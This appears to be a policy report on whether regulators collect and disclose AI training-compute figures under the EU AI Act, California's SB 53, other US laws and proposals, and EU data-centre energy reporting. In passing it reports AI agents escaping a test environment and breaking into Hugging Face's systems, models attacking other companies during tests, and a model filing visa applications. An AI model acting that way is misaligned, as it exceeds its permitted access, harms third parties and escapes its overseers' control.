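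National authorities would see only "10^25" for the invented run, but they would get its energy use to two significant figures. Suppose each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, cooling included. The company would report 3.5 × 10^4 megawatt-hours. An official who could guess the efficiency of the chips to within a factor of two either way would then place the pre-training compute between about 1.8 and 7.2 × 10^25, a narrower range than the order of magnitude was supposed to allow. Anyone who planned to publish rounded compute figures would have to round the energy figures as well. (The EU's separate database of data centres, which a later section covers, records facilities instead of models.)

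The AI Office gets information from the completed form only by requesting it, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. Each request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary for the authority's work. Only downstream developers receive their part of the form without an official request, and that part contains nothing on training compute.

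Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code. The compute data are therefore split between the Commission, which holds the notifications, and the companies, which hold the more detailed records until someone requests them. If researchers ever gain access to the Commission's files, they might find only one compute figure for many of the models.

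### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects confidential business information and trade secrets in particular, with exceptions under the EU's trade-secrets directive for cases such as journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy, *Article 78*. It also protects inspections, investigations, and public and national security, according to another copy, also titled *Article 78*.

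This differs from statistical confidentiality because the Commission collects the figures to enforce the law and may use them against the company that filed them. Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. That could be a bigger problem for research than the secrecy, because a historical series of compute figures requires someone to keep the old ones. The Code's ten-year rule applies to the companies' own files.

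Researchers could try requesting the figures under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents that the Commission holds. Article 78 of the AI Act requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so it does not plainly override that right. But under one of the regulation's own exceptions, the Commission must refuse access where release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must still release the parts of a document that no exception covers.

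A researcher who requested a notification would therefore probably get a copy with the compute figure blacked out, if the Commission released anything. The EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole files are confidential in merger and cartel cases, and it might claim the same presumption for AI Act files. But in 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report over the objections of the company that had submitted it. A request might be more likely to succeed if the compute figure is old and the model is no longer on sale.

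### What the public can see

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. The Commission issued a template for the summary on 24 July 2025 (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*). The template covers the kinds and sources of data but has no entry for compute. Providers give the size of the dataset only in ranges too broad for an outsider to calculate compute from the number of tokens. The Code encourages its signatories to consider publishing some or all of their documentation, but does not require them to.

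Article 52 of the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of October 2026, more than a year after the first notifications were due, the Commission does not appear to have published one. Article 52 sets no deadline and does not require the list to include compute figures.

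Even a list of model names would let researchers check whether Epoch AI's estimates place models on the correct side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, since most models listed would have exceeded it. Researchers could also start to test the projection that 103 to 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. The evidence would be imperfect, because the list would include models that the Commission designated on other grounds and omit any whose developer had successfully contested the classification.

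### The scientific panel and other researchers

Members of the Act's scientific panel have the best access of any outside researchers. The panel consists of 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can then designate it as a systemic-risk model.

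Under Article 91, the panel can ask the Commission to request information it needs for its tasks from a company, but it can't demand documents itself. It has to give reasons, and the Commission decides whether to make the request. The Commission can also appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. All of them must keep what they learn confidential, so an expert who saw compute figures while advising the AI Office couldn't use them in a paper about growth in training compute.

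The AI Act gives other researchers no procedure for working with the notifications or the documentation, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives vetted researchers a way to access platforms' data. The AI Act's other channels send information to the Commission. Downstream developers can report suspected violations through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and whistleblowers have a separate tool.

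### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, companies had to comply but the European Commission could not penalise them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it can now demand information, evaluate models, require a company to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The Commission still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office and a company discuss the company's practices, and plans to use its formal powers where these talks are not enough.

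The Commission used them within about a month. Several AI developers had disclosed security incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. The Commission then sent formal requests for information, its first enforcement step under the Act, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported on 1 September that dozens of companies had received the requests.

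According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said questions about safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data went to about 20. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, and said the Commission had sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test the models. The Commission had previously confirmed the requests without naming any recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

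Virkkunen did not mention training compute. The Commission may have asked for it as part of the safety questions, but it hasn't published the requests or the answers. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission was still seeking answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it does not appear to have fined anyone by then. The Commission also hasn't announced how many notifications it has received, although that number would not reveal any company's compute figure.

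### The dispute over secrecy

A competitor could use a compute figure to estimate the size of a model's training dataset. Suppose it works out from the invented model's speed and price that about 2 × 10^11 parameters are active for each token. If it also knows that pre-training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, it can divide that figure by six and by the number of active parameters to get a dataset of 3 × 10^13 tokens. The total that the company files in the EU would make this estimate somewhat too high, because it also includes compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. An itemised report would give the pre-training figure separately, so it would be the most useful kind of report for competitors as well as researchers.

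The security case for confidentiality is weaker for compute figures than for other information companies give the AI Office. Details of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief, but the number of operations in a finished training run would help very little. A better reason for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, links confidentiality to "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. The AI Office also wants companies to talk to it informally while a model is still in training, and they would probably say less if competitors could read the notes. This argument applies mainly to information that companies volunteer, whereas they have to file the compute figure whether or not they trust the Commission.

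A critic writing on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 is structurally unbalanced in companies' favor, because a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence while regulators face a high bar for disclosure. The critic also warns that a mere claim of confidentiality is often enough to obstruct access. For compute, I think the criticism about imbalance is right, but the warning about access goes too far where the regulator is concerned. Article 78 limits what officials may do with a figure once they have it, and does not excuse a company from filing it. The obstruction affects outsiders, who can't check the filed figures or even see how many there are, so Partnership on AI's objection to disclosure "behind closed doors" fits the AI Act well.

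Most of the case for secrecy also weakens with time. A notification about a run that has not started reveals a company's plans, but two years later competitors have usually seen the model and moved on to larger ones. Article 78 sets no date after which the Commission may release a figure. The Code gives national authorities only the order of magnitude, evidently to make the figure less sensitive. The Commission could publish figures in that form once a model has been on sale for a while. "10^25" covers a tenfold range, about as wide as Epoch AI's "confident" label, but it would come from the company's records instead of an outsider's estimate.

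## US state laws and federal proposals that use compute as a trigger

On 29 September 2025, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but does not require them to report to the state or publish how many they used. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and most federal proposals from 2026 also use compute only to decide which companies to cover.

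### Which companies SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

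The definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs. On the plainest reading, the hypothetical run from the first section comes to 4.3 × 10^25 operations, and the company has no duties under SB 53. The widest count, 1.3 × 10^26, would put the run above the threshold.

The definition also leaves open whether a fused multiply-and-add step is one operation or two. Suppose a run comes to 1.8 × 10^26 operations when each fused step counts as two. A company that counted each step as one would get about 9 × 10^25 and could conclude that the law did not apply. Officials might never notice, because the company files neither number and SB 53, unlike the abandoned federal rule, does not require it to confirm that it has nothing to report.

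A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. A company can therefore have duties before it finishes a training run. The wording refers to the compute the developer itself uses, so a small firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model is apparently not covered.

The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easier to check than compute because many companies publish it or have audited accounts.

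Outsiders have to guess which models are above the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, reported that outside analysts put only a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other large companies to follow soon. Such estimates can easily be wrong about a single model. If Epoch AI estimated a model's training compute at 1.5 × 10^26, it would still be unclear whether SB 53 applied, even if Epoch labeled the estimate "confident".

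### What developers have to publish

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model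 that evades human control.

The framework is a separate public document that the company must review every year. It covers ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. Neither list includes training compute. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures and requires companies only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

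Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and for most of the documents they must keep the full version for five years.

If a company stated that SB 53 required its transparency report, readers would know that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Without that statement, the report is weak evidence that the model exceeds the threshold, because a company can meet the requirement with a system card, a general document that developers often publish with new models, including smaller ones.

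### What the state receives

Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

The law does not prescribe what a summary contains. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of contents, including one figure for compute. A developer would report how much of the compute it uses to run models internally goes to models used for sensitive work such as AI research, as a share of the total. It could measure this in FLOP, chip-hours or generated tokens, averaged over a month. A rising share might show that the company was automating its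 research.

This would not directly reveal training compute, but it would help with a problem in Epoch AI's estimates of companies' total compute, which combine training, research and service to customers. Charnock and colleagues accept that the figure could reveal strategy, and that competitors might speed up their own automation in response. They suggest publishing a rounded or normalised version and giving details to regulators or, under a non-disclosure agreement, to third parties. California has not made their list mandatory.

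Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but again has no entry for compute.

Few incidents trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that this incident did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the law limits critical incidents to cases such as death, injury, or a model's use of deception outside an evaluation in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

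SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries on internal use and reports from whistleblowing employees from California's Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request state documents. Officials may pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. That provision does not mention the summaries on internal use, or researchers. The law has no procedure for approving research projects.

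From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. Anonymity may be hard to achieve because there are so few developers that readers could match an incident to press coverage. Neither report will contain compute data, because the state does not collect any.

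### Reviewing the threshold without the data

The California Department of Technology must recommend whether the Legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, each year starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell before training whether the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether people outside the company can verify the result.

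A compute threshold does well on the first two points but badly on the third unless companies publish their compute figures, which SB 53 does not require. The Department would also need to know how many models a new threshold would cover. It will probably have to rely on outside estimates for this, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in 2024 even after surveying the companies.

The review exists partly because a compute threshold can miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment cites DeepSeek's models, which were below the threshold in 2025 even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models. It adds that efficiency gains could bring more dangerous models below 10^26 operations.

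*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report published on 10 November, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It calls the law a critical first step. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies early choices that will shape the law for years, such as which companies to cover and how detailed the safety frameworks should be.

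Their report is a sympathetic account. One author now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, though both did the work before they moved. The Hugging Face case supports the call for better incident reporting. For compute, however, the law falls short of "trust but verify", because California relies on each company to decide whether it is above 10^26 and has no routine way to check. Officials could presumably demand the figure while investigating a violation, but they would first need a reason to suspect one. According to CNA, a company can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

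### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. With SB 315, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their safeguards, beginning in 2028.

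The duties that Broadband Breakfast describes for the two states do not include reporting a compute figure, but an auditor could still obtain one. To confirm that a company had applied its safeguards to every covered model, an Illinois auditor would need a list of its models and a way to tell which were covered, and might reasonably ask for the compute calculation. The figure would stay with the auditor unless someone had a duty to publish it.

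Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states create a national standard by adopting matching laws before Congress acts. If every state copied SB 53's duties, no state would collect training compute figures for researchers to use, and companies could resist a new request for them as a departure from the common standard.

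### Executive Order 14409 and its secret framework

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary review framework. Under the framework, officials can examine a new model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) reported in August that the White House intended to keep the framework secret and that the order did not require the group to disclose how it assesses models.

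Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether compute helps determine which models the government reviews, or whether companies provide compute figures during a review. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). As of December 2026, the White House does not appear to have released it.

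De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, proposes that officials publish a compute or capability threshold for AI review but keep the tests secret. Export-control rules have long published thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor performance, while the government's assessment methods stay classified. Compute would serve only as a first screen, since a developer can structure training to stay below a threshold, and training that takes little compute after the main run can change what a model does. De Mooy would combine it with capability evaluations, checks for later changes to a model, and the power to update the criteria.

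This seems workable, because a company could misuse little from knowing that the threshold is 10^26, whereas knowing the test questions might help it train a model to pass. De Mooy also wants annual unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If the trigger were a public compute threshold, the number of models reviewed would give researchers a minimum count of models above it, though a voluntary scheme would miss models whose developers declined to take part.

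### Incident reporting by announcement

On 9 October 2026, Axios published a statement from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had set up five days earlier ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure to the State Department that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that AI companies must notify the government of security incidents involving their models and remedy them, as a matter of national security. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

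This probably did not create a legal duty. On 17 October, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still describing the visa incident as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to make its recommendations. As De Mooy notes about the June order, the President cannot create new mandatory rules without powers that Congress has already granted. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its survey, grants such powers, but the accounts of the October statement do not mention it.

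Neither account mentions compute or a plan to publish the reports. Including a model's training compute in incident reports could help researchers examine whether incidents become more common with scale, but they would also need compute figures for comparable models that caused no incident.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress that would regulate the largest models is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its safety rules come from the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. De Mooy reports that the draft also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The sponsors divided the draft because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Eleven bills with most of the draft's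 contents cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill posted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, copies much of SB 53's definition. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications. Its wording leaves the same doubts as SB 53's about synthetic data, teacher models and fused steps.

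Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and undergo annual independent audits, according to a summary by the legislation-tracking service BillTrack50. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would also continually assess the largest developers. Neither BillTrack50 nor Saxena describes a requirement to file or publish a compute figure. As under SB 53, the company would calculate its own compute to determine whether it was covered.

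Whether a company counts as large would depend on its revenue and its AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Another proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would base coverage partly on what a company spends on compute. In May 2026, the group urged the administration to make companies pass a security review before they could win government contracts, as reported in CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The table compares these tests with those of SB 53. The dollar amounts for the FRONTIER Act come from an unofficial summary, PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

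| Measure | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
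| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 operations | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | None | At least $100 million a year on compute to train frontier models, or $500 million in yearly AI revenue |

Tests based on money and tests based on compute can select different companies. If the chips from the first section, which deliver 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40% utilisation, each cost $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A company could train one such model, spend far less than $1 billion in three years, and fall outside the FRONTIER Act's two upper tiers.

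At the same invented price, the $100 million in the advocacy group's proposal buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the price per operation halved, it would buy 1.4 × 10^26. A spending threshold therefore corresponds to more compute as chips improve, without anyone having to amend the law. It also suits accountants, who already keep the figures. But a researcher can't work out one model's compute from a company's yearly spending without knowing what the company paid for chips and how many runs it made. Casper and colleagues' proposal to track both cost and compute avoids that problem.

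LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as its last action. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the separate bills could be combined for a floor vote in December. Instead, on 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would expand independent verification and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. She had not released its full text by the end of the month. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

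### Proposals that would require more

A bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs would make training compute something to disclose instead of a trigger. It would have the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, set transparency requirements for foundation models. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, the sponsors want developers to publish details of the computing power used in training, along with summaries of the training data and of how a model handles high-risk questions.

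The bill would exempt fully open-source models, but researchers could often still calculate the compute used to train them from what their developers publish. The phrase "details on the computational power" is a larger source of uncertainty, because the Commission would have to decide whether it meant a total, what the total included and how precise it had to be. Congress has not enacted the bill.

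In September 2026, senators proposed another measure that would have the Commission enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation published a second proposal in October. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that it would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, giving the federal government a closer view of that work. The proposal covers AI's role in development, not the amount of training compute. One way to measure that role would be the share of internal inference that Charnock and colleagues propose. The proposal is an advocacy group's framework, and companies would not have to comply unless Congress made it law.

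Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold federal charters and would bar any company from owning both computing infrastructure and the AI systems that run on it. A developer would then have to buy its training compute from a separate company. As a side effect, that company's bills and usage records could be used to check the developer's own figures. The Future of Life Institute proposed a chip registry to provide much the same check. In late November, the charter act was still only a framework.

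### Should independent reviews be public?

Several of these plans rely on independent reviewers, who would see far more than the public does. Companies are reluctant to give reviewers access because it can expose trade secrets and private data, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. Charnock and colleagues add that a detailed account of a company's safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them, so they propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted third parties.

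The argument for publishing a review is that readers cannot otherwise judge how thorough it was. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Because the researchers published the report, readers could at least see these limits. A confidential review with the same limits might have looked like a clean result.

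De Mooy similarly argues that nobody outside government can evaluate or correct its reviews if officials report nothing about them. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments. De Mooy would keep specific technical findings classified but disclose that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended.

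In October, Politico revealed a draft bill from Anthropic that would have independent evaluators under the Commerce Department determine whether a model was dangerous enough to stop. AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries, which Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises as a conflict of interest. Anthropic replied that the bill contained sensible policies it had advocated openly since June. If companies pay the evaluators, there is a stronger case for publishing at least the scope and conclusions of their evaluations.

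A reviewer could keep the details of safeguards secret and still publish a model's training compute to one significant figure. The security argument for secrecy hardly applies to that number, as with the EU filings.

### What a federal law would leave to the states

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If a court counted compute reporting as risk transparency, states could no longer introduce a compute reporting requirement. The bill itself does not appear to require developers to report compute, so no public body in the United States would then routinely collect that figure.

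Trahan's November revision would replace this with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. California could then presumably add a compute figure to its transparency reports, if someone decided that this made its law more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. That might be difficult to judge for a rule that collected data for research without directly reducing any danger.

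Industry and privacy advocates disagree about how much freedom states should have to regulate AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December between the two sides. Matt Schruers of the trade association CCIA argued for one national approach, saying that differing rules and definitions are costly, particularly for small businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. The cost argument is weaker for compute reporting than for most rules, because few small businesses can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, and a company that has to compare its compute with a threshold already has the figure it would report.

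Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. A federal bill that overrides stronger state laws will therefore be harder to pass in 2027. As of 1 December, Democratic leaders had not decided how the new Congress would handle AI legislation.

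## Data-centre reporting in the EU and the United States

Training a large model takes a lot of electricity, and governments have begun to ask data centres how much they use. The answers could indirectly provide compute figures, because someone who knows a building's electricity use can estimate how many chips it runs. The EU has collected such data since 2024 but keeps each facility's figures secret. The United States plans its first national survey for 2027.

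### What EU data centres report

A 2023 revision of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data-centre operators to report their energy and water use. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, of March 2024, sets out the details and covers every data centre with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts.

Operators report their energy demand and consumption, water input and reuse of waste heat, according to Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, an analysis by a group of London barristers. The regulation also defines four indicators of sustainability:

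| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total energy divided by the energy the IT equipment uses |
| Water usage effectiveness | Water used per unit of IT energy |
| Energy reuse factor | Share of the energy that is reused, for example to heat homes |
| Renewable energy factor | Share of the energy that comes from renewable sources |

Dividing a facility's total electricity consumption by its power usage effectiveness (PUE) gives the electricity its computers used, which helps in estimating compute.

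Under Article 5 of the regulation, the Commission can see all the reported data, and each member state can see the data for centres on its own territory. The public gets only totals for each country and for the EU. Paragraph 5 requires officials to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It also classifies this information as commercially sensitive under the EU's two main access laws, Regulation 1049/2001 and the directive on environmental information. A researcher who requests one facility's figures will therefore be refused, whereas the AI Act's confidentiality rule still allows a researcher to argue about a particular document.

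The database is also far from complete. Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026), an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, reported in April that about 770 facilities had filed, or 36% of those that should have, which implies a total of about 2,100 eligible facilities. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) gives 770 as the number of facilities that have to report, but it appears to confuse the facilities that filed with those the law covers.

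The gaps make even the published totals hard to use. Reporting facilities consumed 20.7 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to topontiki.gr's *Η ΕΕ κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers* (2026). That implies a 2024 total of about 16.4 TWh, only about a quarter of the International Energy Agency's figure of 68 TWh for all EU data centres that year, as cited in InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). Centres below 500 kilowatts explain part of the difference. Some of the 26% growth may also come from more operators filing, but outsiders can't work out how much.

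### Where the confidentiality clause came from

In its first draft, from December 2023, the Commission planned to publish the data "in aggregated form". In the consultation that followed, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article, which would make all data on individual centres confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Schmidt and Joyner found that the Commission added it to the final text almost word for word. In early 2025, a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep the data confidential.

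According to Landmark Chambers, the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and position papers, and it rejected other changes that Microsoft and DigitalEurope had requested. But the barristers could not find a detailed official explanation for this clause.

Microsoft argued that electricity and data-traffic figures would let competitors see where demand was strongest and where to invest. It also warned that bandwidth figures would let attackers work out how much traffic they needed to overwhelm a facility, and that electricity figures could help them identify strategically important sites.

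The argument about bandwidth is a good reason to withhold bandwidth figures, but it hardly applies to a building's electricity use over the previous year. The argument about competitors is stronger, at least for recent figures, because a large rise in one facility's consumption reveals something about the operator's business. Delaying publication would address much of that concern, but the clause doesn't provide for a delay.

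The Commission told Investigate Europe that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is fair regarding aggregation, but the first draft did not contain the clause about access requests. An anonymous EU official said the Commission had analysed the feedback and adopted a text reflecting it, as it usually does. Microsoft said it supports greater transparency about data centres "while protecting confidential business information". DigitalEurope did not respond.

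People close to the Commission gave the more practical reason that operators might stop reporting, despite their legal duty, if it published figures for each centre. Almost two-thirds of eligible facilities had failed to report even though they were promised confidentiality. Compliance might have been lower still without that promise, but the obvious remedy for missing reports is to enforce the duty.

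### The objection under the Aarhus Convention

Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of the Belgian Constitutional Court, said the clause was "clearly in violation". Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, said officials should decide case by case what deserves commercial protection.

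Landmark Chambers argues that data on a facility's energy and water use almost certainly count as environmental information, so authorities must release them on request unless an exception applies. One exception protects commercial information, but authorities must interpret it narrowly and weigh the harm to the company against the public interest in disclosure. Article 5 of the regulation makes that judgement for all data centres at once.

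Two precedents make the clause hard to defend. In case C-266/09, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh the interests in each individual case, even if legislators set criteria to guide them. The Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee, which considers complaints under the treaty, found Slovakia in breach after its nuclear authority declared whole categories of information confidential. The EU could have relied on the Convention's separate exception for public security, but the clause mentions only commercial interests.

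The objection to a blanket rule against disclosure looks strong. It is less certain how much data would be released without the rule, because officials could still refuse individual requests after weighing the interests. The Convention has a stricter disclosure requirement for information on emissions, but this might not apply because most emissions from a data centre's electricity occur at power stations elsewhere.

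A successful challenge would only indirectly help researchers who study training compute. It could give them access to facilities' electricity figures, but the number of operations in a training run is hard to describe as environmental information. A request for the energy used to train a model, which the AI Act's documentation also covers, would be more likely to succeed.

### Labels instead of consumption figures

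On 19 May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall to delete what they called "Microsoft's amendment". Pollet (2026), in *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*, described the signatories as a "Greens-heavy coalition". Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, reported that the Commission was already revising the legislation but intended to keep the clause largely intact.

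The Commission presented its new rules on 21 September. Each data centre that has filed its data will get a public label, with the first labels issued by 15 August 2027. The label will grade the centre's energy efficiency and water efficiency separately, from A to G. The centre's other data will remain confidential, and InfoCom notes that the label won't show total electricity consumption.

This omission makes the label almost useless for estimating compute. A small server room and a building with 100,000 AI chips could both have a PUE of 1.2 and get the same grade.

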